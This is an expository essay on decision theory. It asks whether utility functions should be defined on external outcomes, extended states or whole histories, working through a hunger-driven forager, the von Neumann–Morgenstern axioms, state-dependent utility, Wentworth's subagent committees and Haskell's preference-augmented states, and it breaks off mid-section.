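# Utility over histories and extended states for agents whose preferences depend on their internal state

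## States, histories and what a utility function is defined on

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that an agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. In most textbook examples, the outcomes are external to the agent, such as sums of money, holidays or flats. But some agents' preferences also depend on their own condition. A hungry animal prefers a meal to a rest, but once fed, it prefers the rest. A theorist can account for this by changing the function's domain, the set of things to which it assigns numbers. They can assign utility to the condition of the world and the agent together, or to the whole course of events.

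### A forager with one internal variable

A small example shows the problem. A forager has an energy level *e*, a whole number from 0 to 6. At each step it either eats, which raises *e* by 2 up to a maximum of 6, or rests, which lowers *e* by 1 down to a minimum of 0. Food is always available, and there is no randomness. Level 3 is the forager's set point, the level of an internal variable that the body or a designer treats as best. Its distance from the set point, *d* = |*e* − 3|, measures its need. Biologists and modellers call such a measure a drive. By this measure, an overfull forager at 6 is as badly off as a starving one at 0.

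Here are five steps in the life of a forager that starts at energy 1.

| Step | Energy before | Action | Energy after | Distance from 3, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | eat | 3 | 2 → 0 |
| 2 | 3 | rest | 2 | 0 → 1 |
| 3 | 2 | eat | 4 | 1 → 1 |
| 4 | 4 | rest | 3 | 1 → 0 |
| 5 | 3 | eat | 5 | 0 → 2 |

The forager eats at step 1 and again at step 5. The first meal removes all of its need, while the meal at step 5 creates as much need as the first removed. An onlooker who recorded each only as "a meal" would see no difference between them.

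The external state is the condition of the world outside the agent at one moment. For the forager, this is "food within reach" at every step. The internal state consists of the variables inside the agent that its choices can change. The forager's only such variable is its energy. An extended state combines the external state with whatever internal state or memory the agent's preferences depend on. For example, the forager's extended state might be "food within reach, energy 3". If the forager also cared how long ago it last ate, its extended state would have to include the number of steps since its last meal.

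A history is the full sequence of states and actions, up to now or to the end. The table shows the history 1, eat, 3, rest, 2, eat, 4, rest, 3, eat, 5. Many authors call this a "trajectory". Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, build histories from observations and actions instead, because an agent may not see the whole state. The forager senses its energy exactly, so both definitions give the same history.

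### Preferences, lotteries and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes preferring one option to another as taking it to be more desirable or more choice-worthy. Many economists identify preference with choice behaviour, while most philosophers think of it as a judgement that explains the behaviour. The behavioural reading is easier to apply to a forager. On both readings, preference compares options but does not in itself assign them numbers.

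An agent's utilities can be derived from its preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, and its expected utility is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose the forager prefers ending the day at energy 3 to ending it at 2, and prefers 2 to 0. We offer it a choice between energy 2 for certain and a lottery that leaves it at 3 with probability *p* and at 0 otherwise, and adjust *p* until the forager is indifferent. If we set *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(3) = 1, the lottery's expected utility is *p*, so *u*(2) = *p*.

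If the break-even probability is 2/3, the answer fits a utility of 1 − *d*/3, in which every unit of distance lowers utility by the same amount. If it is 8/9, the answer fits 1 − *d*²/9, in which the first unit lowers utility by 1/9 and the last by 5/9. Both functions rank the energy levels by distance from the set point, so it takes lotteries to find out how much each unit matters.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), found the conditions under which numbers of this kind exist. There are four, which people call axioms:

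- Completeness: for any two lotteries A and B, the agent likes A at least as much as B, or B at least as much as A, or both (in which case it is indifferent).
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then there is some probability *p* at which it is indifferent between B and a lottery that yields A with probability *p* and C otherwise.
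- Independence: mixing the same third lottery C, in the same proportion, into both A and B never changes which of them it prefers.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on the outcomes whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the agent does. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit. For example, tripling 1 − *d*/3 and subtracting 3 gives −*d*, which represents the same preferences. An animal whose choices satisfy the axioms has a utility function in this sense, whether or not its brain calculates utilities.

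Each of the axioms can be disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example against completeness is that someone might reasonably decline to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty. The usual defence of transitivity is that an agent who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay to trade around the loop and end up with what it started with and less money. Continuity seems wrong to people who think they would accept no chance of death for $10, but the same people accept a small chance of death when they cross a road to pick up a $10 bill.

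Independence has the best-known counterexample, from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with 33 chances in 100 of $2,500, 66 of $2,400 and one of nothing. Removing the 66 chances of $2,400 that both options share leaves a choice between 34 chances in 100 of $2,400 and 33 chances in 100 of $2,500, and many of the same people then prefer the chance of $2,500. This violates independence, at least if the outcomes are only sums of money.

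### States or histories as outcomes

Von Neumann and Morgenstern start from a set of outcomes, which "could be anything", including amounts of money, goods and events, according to EconPort's *Von Neumann-Morganstern Expected Utility Theory*, a teaching page for economics students. Outcomes could also be momentary states or histories. Bowling and colleagues state the expected utility theorem for histories, applying the same four axioms to lotteries over finite histories. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also states the theorem for any finite set of histories.

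The theorem therefore does not determine what a utility function should be defined on, and someone has to choose. Take two foragers that both start at energy 3. One rests, rests and eats, so its energy goes to 2, 1 and then 3. The other rests, eats and rests, so its energy goes to 2, 4 and then 3. If the outcomes are final energy levels, the utility function must give both histories the same number. It can rank the second above the first if the outcomes are histories, because the second forager never comes within one step of starvation. Both ways of valuing satisfy the axioms, each over its own set of lotteries. Using final states is the stronger assumption, since it forces indifference between any two histories that end in the same state.

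In the textbook chapter *Separability*, Schwarz calls a proposition a "concern" if it settles everything the agent ultimately cares about. Someone who wants only to be rich and to be famous has four concerns, one for each combination of having or lacking the two, and no other detail of the world matters to them. A set of outcomes is fine-grained enough when each outcome settles which concern holds. "The forager has a meal" is too coarse if the forager cares about its energy. For an agent that cares about how something goes over time, a concern can be a list with one entry per moment, which Schwarz calls a time stream. The distances after each step in the table form the time stream ⟨0, 1, 1, 0, 2⟩.

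The domain of a utility function can include more than the agent's internal state. In *The Domain of Your Utility Function* (2009), Peter de Blanc argues that utility can depend on any feature of a possible future. He is responding to the argument that, because the outside world can influence your decisions only through your mind, you can only care about your own future experiences. He replies that the calculation does take place in your mind, now, but the futures it evaluates can contain anything. A reader's comment under the post gives a test case. One pill cures your dying friend but leaves you convinced for life that he died, and another lets him die but leaves you convinced that he is well. Most people would presumably choose the cure. An extended state can represent such preferences because it includes the external state as well as the internal one.

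### Decision processes, policies and rewards

The standard model of choice over many steps is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward. The forager's decision process has seven states, one for each energy level, and two actions, each of which has only one possible result in a given state.

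The name comes from the Markov property, under which the future depends on the past only through the present state. A forager at energy 3 that rests will be at 2, whether it reached 3 by eating or by resting. The property constrains how the state changes but not what the agent prefers, so an agent in a Markov world can still care how it reached its present state.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "eat at energy 2 or below, otherwise rest". From any starting level, this policy leads the forager into the cycle 4, 3, 2, with an average distance of 2/3 from the set point. No policy does better in the long run, because both actions move the forager off level 3 and it needs at least three steps to get back.

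Policies can also involve chance, and they can depend on the whole history instead of the present state, as they do in the framework of Bowling and colleagues. A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every history, which is the product of the environment's probability for each observation and the policy's probability for each action. Suppose the forager starts at 3 and tosses a fair coin at each of two steps to decide whether to eat or rest. Its energy then runs through 5 and 6, 5 and 4, 2 and 4, or 2 and 1, each with probability 1/4. Choosing a policy therefore means choosing a lottery over histories, which is how the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to behaviour over time. If only the final level counts, the two histories that end at 4 are the same outcome, and the lottery has three outcomes instead of four.

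A reward is a number that the agent receives at each step. It is a Markov reward if it depends only on the current state and action, and sometimes the next state. One candidate for the forager is minus its distance from the set point after the step, which gives 0, −1, −1, 0 and −2 for the five steps in the table. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ, which is usually between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, every step counts equally and the table's rewards add up to −4. With γ = 1/2, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the total is −0.875, of which the overeating at step 5 contributes only −0.125. A sum like this assigns a number to a history, but not every utility over histories has that form, and Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom to guarantee it.

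### Three meanings of "state"

In a Markov decision process, a state describes how things stand at one moment. External states and extended states both do this, but they differ in how much they include.

Decision theorists often use "state" to mean something else. As the philosopher Orri Stefansson sets it out, a decision problem has options, outcomes, and states of the world (or "states of nature") that determine which outcome each option leads to. In the theory that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, states are the features of the world that the agent cannot control and is unsure about. The standard example is whether it will rain, since a walk without an umbrella is comfortable if it stays dry and miserable if it rains. The forager faces no uncertainty of this kind, but it would if the berries might be unripe.

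Savage also assumed that learning which state is actual doesn't change how the agent ranks outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this condition state neutrality. Economists usually use "state-dependent utility" for cases where this condition fails and the states are states of nature.

Hunger is a state in a third sense, a condition of the agent's body. For a single decision, a theorist could treat it as a state of nature, since the forager cannot change the energy it has at that instant. This does not work over several steps, because whether the forager is hungry at step 4 depends on what it did at steps 1 to 3. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, usually count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. The forager has to eat or rest to reach energy 3, so by this convention its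 energy is part of the environment's state, even though it is inside the animal.

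## Why a ranking of external outcomes fails for an agent that gets hungry

The forager prefers a meal at some energy levels and a rest at others, so no assignment of numbers to meals and rests can represent its preferences. This argument uses only the ranking of options, not the axioms about lotteries.

### The reversal argument

Suppose the forager prefers whichever action leaves it closer to its set point of 3. Then:

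1. At energy 1 it prefers eating to resting. Eating brings it to 3, and resting brings it to 0.
2. At energy 4 it prefers resting to eating. Resting brings it to 3, and eating brings it to 6.
3. A utility function on the set {meal, rest} consists of two numbers, *u*(meal) and *u*(rest), and neither changes with energy.
4. To match the preference at energy 1, *u*(meal) must be greater than *u*(rest). To match the preference at energy 4, it must be smaller.

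No pair of numbers meets both conditions, but a function of the action and the energy together can. The simplest such function is minus the distance between the energy and its set point after the action.

| Energy before | Utility of a meal | Utility of a rest | Forager prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −3 | meal |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | meal |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | meal |
| 3 | −2 | −1 | rest |
| 4 | −3 | 0 | rest |
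| 5 | −3 | −1 | rest |
| 6 | −3 | −2 | rest |

A ranking of external outcomes still fails if the outcomes include the number of meals eaten. A forager that starts at energy 1, eats twice and rests once is at energy 4 and prefers to rest. After three more rests it is back at energy 1 and prefers to eat, although it has still eaten only two meals. The forager's starting energy and its full sequence of meals and rests together determine how hungry it is, but a utility function that uses this sequence is a function of histories.

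A meal at energy 1 and a meal at energy 4 are different outcomes, but distinguishing them already puts energy into the utility function's domain, which is all the argument requires. In this example food matters only through its effect on energy, so utility could be a function of the energy after the action, with no external part. A forager that also preferred berries to roots would need both an internal and an external part.

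The forager's ranking of foraging and resting can reverse with its reserves while its goal stays the same. Higginson, McNamara and Houston (2016), in *Fatness and fitness*, computed the best behaviour for a model animal that must forage to avoid starving but is exposed to predators only while foraging. Its only goal is to minimise its death rate. The best strategy is to forage when reserves are at 19 units or below and to rest when they are higher.

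### Does the forager lose anything by reversing?

The forager can gain from paying to eat at one time and paying to rest at another, even though a record of only its meals and rests would make it look like an agent with circular preferences that pays to trade around a loop. Suppose it pays a coin at energy 1 to eat instead of resting, and later pays another coin at energy 4 to rest instead of eating. The first choice brings it to energy 3 instead of 0, and the second brings it to 3 instead of 6. If being three units closer to energy 3 matters more to it than a coin, it gains both times.

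The biologists Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, describe a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee straight after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. No principle of rational choice forbids this apparent cycle, because the diner's state changes between the choices.

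If changes of state can explain so many apparent violations, what would a real one look like? A participant in *Against utility functions*, a 2014 discussion on the forum LessWrong, asked this after noticing that nearly every circular preference he could think of had the form "I prefer A to B at one time and B to A at another". Another participant answered that a von Neumann–Morgenstern agent has preferences over whole histories of the world, so one cannot isolate the effect of having an apple instead of an orange. A third described a robot car built to drive as many miles as possible, which burns all its fuel every day and fills up again. More fuel helps the car when its tank is empty but not when it is full. This participant contrasted the car with someone who keeps paying to swap an apple for an orange and back again without ever eating either.

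An agent has lost out if another course of action open to it would have given it everything else it cares about, at every step, and left it with more money. Returning to the same extended state with less money is not enough to show this. The car ends every day with an empty tank and a fuel bill, but it has covered the miles. A forager that follows the cycle 4, 3, 2 and pays a coin for each meal is back at energy 4 every three steps, one coin poorer. It has not lost out, because the meals kept it near its set point, and it would have fallen to energy 0 if it had refused to pay. Someone who accepts both fruit swaps has lost out, because refusing them would have left that person with the same fruit at the end, no hungrier at any point, and two coins richer.

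A utility function on extended states excludes the fruit swaps but allows the hunger reversal. Let *U*(*f*, *e*, *m*) be the utility of holding fruit *f* at energy *e* with *m* coins, and suppose both swaps happen before energy changes. An agent that pays a coin to swap the apple for the orange must have *U*(orange, *e*, *m* − 1) > *U*(apple, *e*, *m*). If it then pays another coin to swap back, it must have *U*(apple, *e*, *m* − 2) > *U*(orange, *e*, *m* − 1). Together these give *U*(apple, *e*, *m* − 2) > *U*(apple, *e*, *m*), so the agent would have to prefer having fewer coins. In the hunger case, one inequality is at energy 1 and the other at energy 4, so they cannot be combined to give a contradiction.

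The participant who described the fruit swaps jokingly made an exception for people who pay to troll the other trader. A utility function over histories could count the fun of swapping, which raises the worry that some such function fits any behaviour.

People are harder to judge than foragers, because nobody has a list of their internal variables. One example from the same discussion is a man who wants a relationship whenever he is single and wants to be single whenever he is in one. One participant calls this a real inconsistency, because the man would not endorse his past choices and might well take a pill that stopped him switching. Another replies that the pill would leave him either single forever or in his present relationship forever, and that he might reasonably refuse both, since people also alternate between sleeping and waking without being irrational. The first participant thinks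 the man always wants both intimacy and freedom, and notices whichever he lacks. If so, his preferences are consistent, like those of a forager with two internal variables, but he hasn't found a way to satisfy both needs.

In animal experiments, researchers can control hunger. Earlier studies reported that an animal's preference between two foods can shift when a third, worse option (a "decoy") is present, which economists treat as irrational. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suspected that the decoy had changed how well fed the animals were. They gave starlings a choice between a larger amount of food after a long delay and a smaller amount after a shorter one. They used two decoys, one of which supplied more food over a session than the other.

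- With no decoys, but with extra food that mimicked the difference in intake, the birds on the lower intake preferred the larger, later amount more strongly (p < 0.01).
- With decoys and no control for intake, six birds showed a shift in the same direction (p = 0.06).
- With decoys and supplementary feeding that equalised intake, another six birds showed no detectable shift (p = 0.68).

A sample of six birds could easily miss a small effect, so the last result does not prove that the decoys had no effect. But the experiment without decoys shows that energy alone can change the preference.

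Changes in hunger do not explain every cycle. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* describes a monkey, Ada, whose choices among foods contained several cycles in a single condition, when she was sated. A difference in feeding condition, like the one between the starlings' treatments, therefore cannot explain them. Some may still be due to chance, since Ada chose only twice between each pair of foods.

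### A separate utility function for each energy level

The forager could have seven utility functions, *u*₀ to *u*₆, each defined only on {meal, rest}, and use the one that matches its current energy. These functions would reproduce every preference in the table above, so the forager's choices do not yet prove that it needs one utility function over actions and energy together.

The difficulty arises because the forager's choices at one energy level don't fix the unit or zero point of its utility function at that level. Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, we can multiply *u*₁ by any positive number and add any constant without changing the forager's choices at energy 1, even between lotteries. The same is true of each of the other six functions separately, so choices within energy levels leave seven units and seven zero points open.

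This matters when the forager can decide how hungry to be. Suppose food will be available tonight, and the forager can either arrive at energy 1 and eat or arrive at energy 4 and rest. Let *u*₁(meal) = 1 and *u*₁(rest) = 0, and let *u*₄(rest) = 1 and *u*₄(meal) = 0. Both evenings score 1. Adding 5 to both values of *u*₁ makes arriving hungry score higher, and subtracting 5 makes arriving full score higher, yet neither change affects any choice at energy 1 or at energy 4. The separate functions therefore don't determine whether the forager should arrive hungry.

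A combined utility counts the forager's distance from the set point both on arrival and afterwards. Arriving at 1 and eating gives a total distance of 2 + 0 = 2, while arriving at 4 and resting gives 1 + 0 = 1, so the forager should arrive at 4.

The units matter too, even for a forager with no control over its energy. Suppose it has to commit to a meal or a rest in advance, and it will be at energy 1 with probability *p* and at energy 4 otherwise. Committing to the meal is better if

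*p* × [*u*₁(meal) − *u*₁(rest)] > (1 − *p*) × [*u*₄(rest) − *u*₄(meal)].

The zero points cancel because only differences appear, but the units affect the decision. If both differences are 3, as in the table, the forager should commit to the meal when *p* is above 1/2. If we double every value of *u*₁, the threshold falls to 1/3.

Economists found the same gap when they studied people whose utility depends on the state of nature. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) illustrates it with Mr Smith, whose wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. In one version, he thinks both results are equally likely but would enjoy money only half as much if she died. When he bets on the operation, a dollar if it succeeds counts for ½ × 1, and a dollar if it fails counts for ½ × ½. A man who enjoyed money equally in both cases and gave success a probability of 2/3 would make exactly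 the same bets. More generally, bets stay the same if we divide the utilities in each state by any positive number, multiply that state's probability by the same number, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

The economist Drèze noted in 2018 that probabilities and the units of state-dependent utilities enter expected utility only as products, so ordinary bets reveal only the products. He showed that an observer can separate the probabilities from the units by using actions that change the probabilities of the states. His example is a sailor who plans to cross from Bermuda to the Azores and may meet a storm, which could cause minor damage or bring down the mast. Taking on a crew makes losing the mast less likely if there is a storm but does not affect the storm itself. Comparing the sailor's preferences with and without the crew reveals how the unit of utility after losing the mast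 relates to the unit after minor damage. To relate either unit to the one for a calm crossing, an observer also needs to know how his choices would respond to tomorrow's weather forecast. In general, the available actions and information must supply as many linearly independent lists of probabilities as there are states. Drèze doubts that many real situations meet the full condition.

Another solution uses a richer set of preferences. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) gives axioms from which an observer can derive both the probabilities and the utilities of someone whose preferences depend on the state of nature. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) adds a second preference relation, over lotteries whose prizes are pairs of a state and an ordinary prize. If these preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern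 axioms and agree with the person's other preferences within each state, their choices fit expected utility with a utility function that depends on the state.

Nobody can offer Mr Smith a choice between "wife alive and $10" and "wife dead and $100", so for him such pairs are hypothetical. Baccelli concludes that any complete solution to the economists' problem needs preferences that go beyond choices. The forager can choose between such pairs because it can change its internal state. When it decides what state to arrive in, it chooses between "energy 1 and a meal" and "energy 4 and a rest". If its choices among such pairs, and among lotteries over them, satisfy the axioms, the theorem gives the combined utility function that the reversal argument pointed to, with one unit and one zero point for all the pairs.

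A forager with a separate utility function for each energy level loses money if it judges everything, including the future, by the function for its present energy. Suppose it has a spare meal that will keep. At energy 4 it ranks a rest above a meal, so it sells the spare meal for one coin. Three rests later it is at energy 1 and buys a meal for three coins. If it had kept the spare meal, it would have had the same energy at every step and two more coins. To avoid the loss, it has to value the meal at energy 4 by what the meal will be worth at energy 1, and a function that covers only energy 4 cannot give that value.

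For a real animal, survival could provide the common scale. In the model of Higginson and colleagues, survival drops much faster when the animal's foraging threshold is too low than when it is too high by the same amount. An animal with low reserves cannot survive a run of failed searches for food, whereas extra weight increases the danger from predators only gradually. We could not infer this asymmetry from the animal's preference for foraging at one level of reserves and resting at another.

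So separate functions are enough only for an agent that never affects its internal state and never has to commit before knowing what that state will be. The forager affects its energy with every action.

### Wentworth's committee

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a more radical alternative in *Why Subagents?* (2019), which drops the assumption that one number can represent how good each state is. His opening example is an agent that prefers pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese and likes a pizza with both toppings best. Between pepperoni and mushroom, it prefers whichever it already has, so it refuses to swap in either direction.

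This refusal differs from indifference, since an indifferent agent would swap back and forth as long as swapping was free. Wentworth treats the refusal as a gap in the agent's preferences, which violates completeness. No one can use the gap to drain the agent's money, because an agent that refuses both swaps cannot be led through a cycle of trades.

Wentworth represents such an agent as a committee whose members must all consent to a change. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, and neither cares about the other's topping. With the pepperoni member's utility listed first, a cheese pizza scores (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1) and both toppings (1, 1). The committee accepts a change only if neither number falls. It therefore moves from cheese to any other pizza, and from either single topping to both, but never between pepperoni and mushroom.

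The order dimension of a set of preferences is the smallest number of committee members that can reproduce it in this way. For the pizza agent, it is 2. Such a committee exists for any preferences without cycles, and a finite one is enough if there are finitely many options.

Wentworth then applies this to preferences that depend on the past. Someone might prefer New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but the reverse after coming from Philadelphia. He splits "New York" into two states, "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia", and keeps splitting states until the preferences depend only on the present state. This is the same step as moving from external states to extended states. The preferences determine how much of the past the split states need to record.

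Because the person in New York has no way to get directly from one version of the city to the other, Wentworth concludes that the agent cannot have a preference between them. He therefore considers the preferences over the split states incomplete, and thinks a committee represents them better than a single combined utility function.

His main example is a financial market, where the hidden variable is the distribution of wealth among the traders. Two traders from *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, can illustrate this. Alice's utility is log *p* + ½ log *m*, where *p* is her number of peppers and *m* her number of mushrooms, with logarithms to base 10. Bob's is ½ log *p* + log *m*. Together they own 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms, and an outsider offers 40 peppers for 25 mushrooms. If Alice owns nearly everything, she effectively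 decides. She gains about 0.15 from the peppers, loses about 0.06 from the mushrooms, and accepts. If Bob owns nearly everything, he gains about 0.07, loses about 0.12, and refuses. An onlooker who knows only the totals sees the same market accept the offer at one time and reject it at another.

The forager's energy corresponds to the market's hidden wealth, but Wentworth's conclusion is weaker for hungry animals because they can choose between energy levels. In his model, the traders never decide to redistribute their wealth, so the market never chooses between two distributions. The forager can get from 1 to 4 by eating twice and resting once, and the energy level it chooses to have by evening reveals which level it prefers. An agent may plausibly lack a preference between hidden states when it cannot move between them, but that is also when separate utility functions cause the least trouble.

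### Replies to the committee

A single utility function can reproduce the pizza agent's refusals if it includes the agent's previous pizza. For example, cheese could have a value of 0, pepperoni and mushroom 1 each, and both toppings together 2, with ½ subtracted whenever the agent changes pizza. An agent with this utility function accepts every change that the committee accepts and refuses to swap pepperoni for mushroom, because 1 − ½ is less than 1. The two accounts make different predictions when the swap comes with extra mushrooms. With enough of them, the agent with the switching penalty would give up its pepperoni, but the pepperoni member of the committee would veto the swap regardless of the amount.

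Switching costs can also arise when an animal's goal doesn't include avoiding switches. When Higginson and colleagues added a risk of predation while the animal moved between foraging and resting, its best strategy had two thresholds for its reserves. The animal forages below the lower threshold, rests above the upper one, and continues its current activity between them. It can therefore forage at one time and rest at another with the same reserves. The extended state should include its current activity, but the animal still has one goal rather than several competing ones.

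Wentworth later changed his mind about the committee's stability. Soares had persuaded him that incomplete preferences make an agent miss gains, and Wentworth and David Lorell set out the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They imagine choosing a pizza together, with these utilities:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
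| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David each veto any change that makes them worse off. John therefore blocks a move from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks a move from anchovy to pepperoni, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They would do better to sign a contract in which each gives up his veto over one of these moves.

Suppose David and John are equally likely to start with a mushroom pizza or an anchovy pizza. They will be offered anchovy if they have mushroom, or pepperoni if they have anchovy. With vetoes, they keep what they have, so David's expected utility is (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and John's is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. With the contract, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni, so David's expected utility rises to 2.5 and John's to 2.

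If they start with anchovy three times out of four, the full contract usually takes David's anchovy away and lowers his expected utility from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having David give up his veto with probability only 1/3. The overall probability of anchovy then stays at 3/4, and the remaining 1/4 shifts from mushroom to pepperoni. Compared with having no contract, David's expected utility rises from 2.5 to 2.75 and John's from 1.25 to 1.5.

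This works whenever the committee prefers some option B to another option A and has no preference between a third option C and either of them. Wentworth and Lorell call such preferences strongly incomplete. If no three options are related this way, a utility function can represent the preferences, provided the agent may turn down swaps between options of equal utility. The original pizza agent, the example that introduced the committee, is such a case. Pepperoni and mushroom are its only pair without a preference, so it can give them the same utility and does not need a committee.

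Soares's dialogue contains a version of the reversal argument, with ownership in place of energy. In his view, the market appears to have hidden state only because the onlooker has chosen the wrong set of outcomes. Nobody should expect Alice and Bob together to have a utility function over total peppers and mushrooms. They more likely have one over assignments of goods to people, in which "Alice gains 25 peppers" and "Bob gains 25 peppers" are different outcomes.

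In the dialogue, Wentworth replies that the larger domain does not remove the vetoes. One trade would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms, and another would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, although both trades together would leave Alice with two more peppers and Bob no worse off. Soares answers that smart traders would accept both trades, and Alice would then give Bob a pepper.

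Wentworth then objects that the traders' utilities have no common unit or zero point, so there is no total for them to maximise. Soares agrees that the utilities are not enough, and says that the traders also need to know what each of them considers fair. The seven separate functions for the forager's energy levels also lacked a common unit and zero point. The forager can set these alone by choosing between energy levels, whereas Alice and Bob have to bargain. Wentworth points out that many systems will never bargain. The pancreas and the thalamus, for example, will not arrange side trades in ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells.

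Not everyone accepts that incomplete preferences lead to missed gains, either. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who has proposed using such preferences to design AI systems that let people shut them down, replied in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that the gains are missed because of a short-sighted veto. He proposes the Caprice Rule, under which a committee does not follow a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good for every member and better for at least one. A committee that holds a mushroom pizza and can foresee both trades will accept the anchovy without a contract, because it leads to the pepperoni. A committee that cannot foresee the second trade will miss it, but it won't know what it missed, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Wentworth answers that an agent can plan ahead and still not know which trades it will get. He regards small decision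 trees, in which every future offer is known, as a poor model of real environments.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) supports Thornley with proofs, some of which cover uncertainty. Under its rule, the agent chooses among the plans that are acceptable now, excluding any that were worse than another of these plans at an earlier stage. An agent that plans ahead with this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, and its preferences stay incomplete. Its choices fill none of the gaps in those preferences if no unforeseen options appear, and there is a permanent limit on how much they can fill if some do. These results seem to me to answer the claim that avoiding sure losses requires complete preferences, although a contract can still help a committee that decides one trade at a time.

 

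In the article's example, a hungry and thirsty mule cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, an observer can predict which one it will reach, but the mule did not prefer that one when it set off. A committee with one member for energy and one for hydration could represent this mule. Both members would still need utilities that depend on the mule's internal state, since the energy member favours hay only while the mule is hungry. The committee would also permit a plan that starves the mule if no other plan keeps hydration as close to its set point, because no alternative would then dominate it. Natural selection would presumably favour a mule that traded one need off against the other, as a single utility function over both would.

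## When an extended state is enough and when the whole history is needed

A forager that wants to keep its energy near 3 doesn't need to remember its past meals, because its current energy reflects everything about them that matters to it. Other agents need to remember more, and a few need to remember their whole history.

### From energy to history and back

The forager's starting energy and its sequence of meals and rests determine its present energy. Any utility function on energy levels therefore gives a utility function on histories. We update the energy step by step through a history and assign that history the utility of the final level. Utility over extended states is thus a special case of utility over histories.

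The order of the actions matters because energy cannot rise above 6. From energy 5, a meal and then a rest lead to 5, while a rest and then a meal lead to 6. A count of meals and rests is therefore not enough to recover the energy.

Converting a utility function on histories into an equivalent one on extended states is harder than the reverse, because it requires a summary of the history that keeps everything the preferences depend on. The whole history always meets this requirement, so the question is whether a smaller summary does too.

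A natural first attempt at defining states is to group histories that the agent likes equally well. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024) do this in *States as goal-directed concepts*. They point out that hungry people sort objects by whether they are edible, while cold people sort the same objects by how much heat they give. Their states are classes of experiences that are equally good for the agent's goal (strictly, classes of probability distributions over experiences). They add that such states need not have the Markov property.

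Two histories can be equally good so far and still leave the forager with different preferences. Starting at 3, it can eat and then rest, which takes it to 5 and then 4, or rest twice, which takes it to 2 and then 1. These histories are equally good because the distances from the set point add up to 3 in each. But the forager prefers to rest after the first and to eat after the second. A summary used for planning therefore has to group histories by what the agent will want from now on.

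### Haskell's grouping of histories

*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) shows how to do this for decisions over a finite number of steps. At each step the agent observes a physical state, which follows a Markov process that the agent cannot influence, and chooses an amount to consume. For the forager, the physical state is "food within reach". The forager's energy depends on what it has eaten, so its energy is part of the past that the agent may need to remember.

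A continuation plan specifies how much to consume now and at every later step, for each way the physical state might develop. Two histories of the same length count as the same if they meet three conditions:

1. They end in the same physical state.
2. Every continuation plan has the same value after one as after the other.
3. They still count as the same after any common next step, in which the agent consumes the same amount and the same physical state follows.

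Two complete histories count as the same if they have equal utility, so the grouping of histories starts at the last step and works backwards.

The third condition can matter when an agent gives the future no weight. Imagine a diner who cares only about the present meal and wants it to differ from the meal before last. After either "berries, roots" or "berries, nuts", this diner wants anything except berries. Because later meals carry no weight, each plan has the same value after either history. At the following meal, however, the first history rules out roots and the second rules out nuts, so a group containing both histories would not tell us what the diner wants then. If the diner gave later meals any weight, the second condition would already separate the two histories, because a plan with roots at the following meal would be worse after the first.

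How fine the grouping is depends on the preferences and the time left. For example, a forager might care only about not being at energy 0 after its last step.

| Steps left | Energy levels that form one group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0–1; 2–6 |
| 2 | 0–2; 3–6 |
| 3 | 0; 1–3; 4–6 |

With one step left, all that matters about the forager's energy is whether it is 0 or 1, because a rest would then leave it at 0. With three steps left, energy 0 needs its own group, because a meal followed by two rests ends at 0 from there but not from any higher level. For the original forager, which cares about its distance from 3, all seven levels must stay separate even at the last step, because no two levels give the same pair of utilities for a meal and a rest.

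Haskell calls the result a preference-augmented state, which is the physical state plus whatever memory the preferences require. The method never merges two physical states, even if the agent does not care about the difference between them, so "smallest" means the smallest addition to the physical state.

### The axioms and the minimality result

The grouping is useful only if the agent can evaluate plans one step at a time. Haskell derives this from six axioms about preferences between "life paths", each of which combines a past with a plan for the future:

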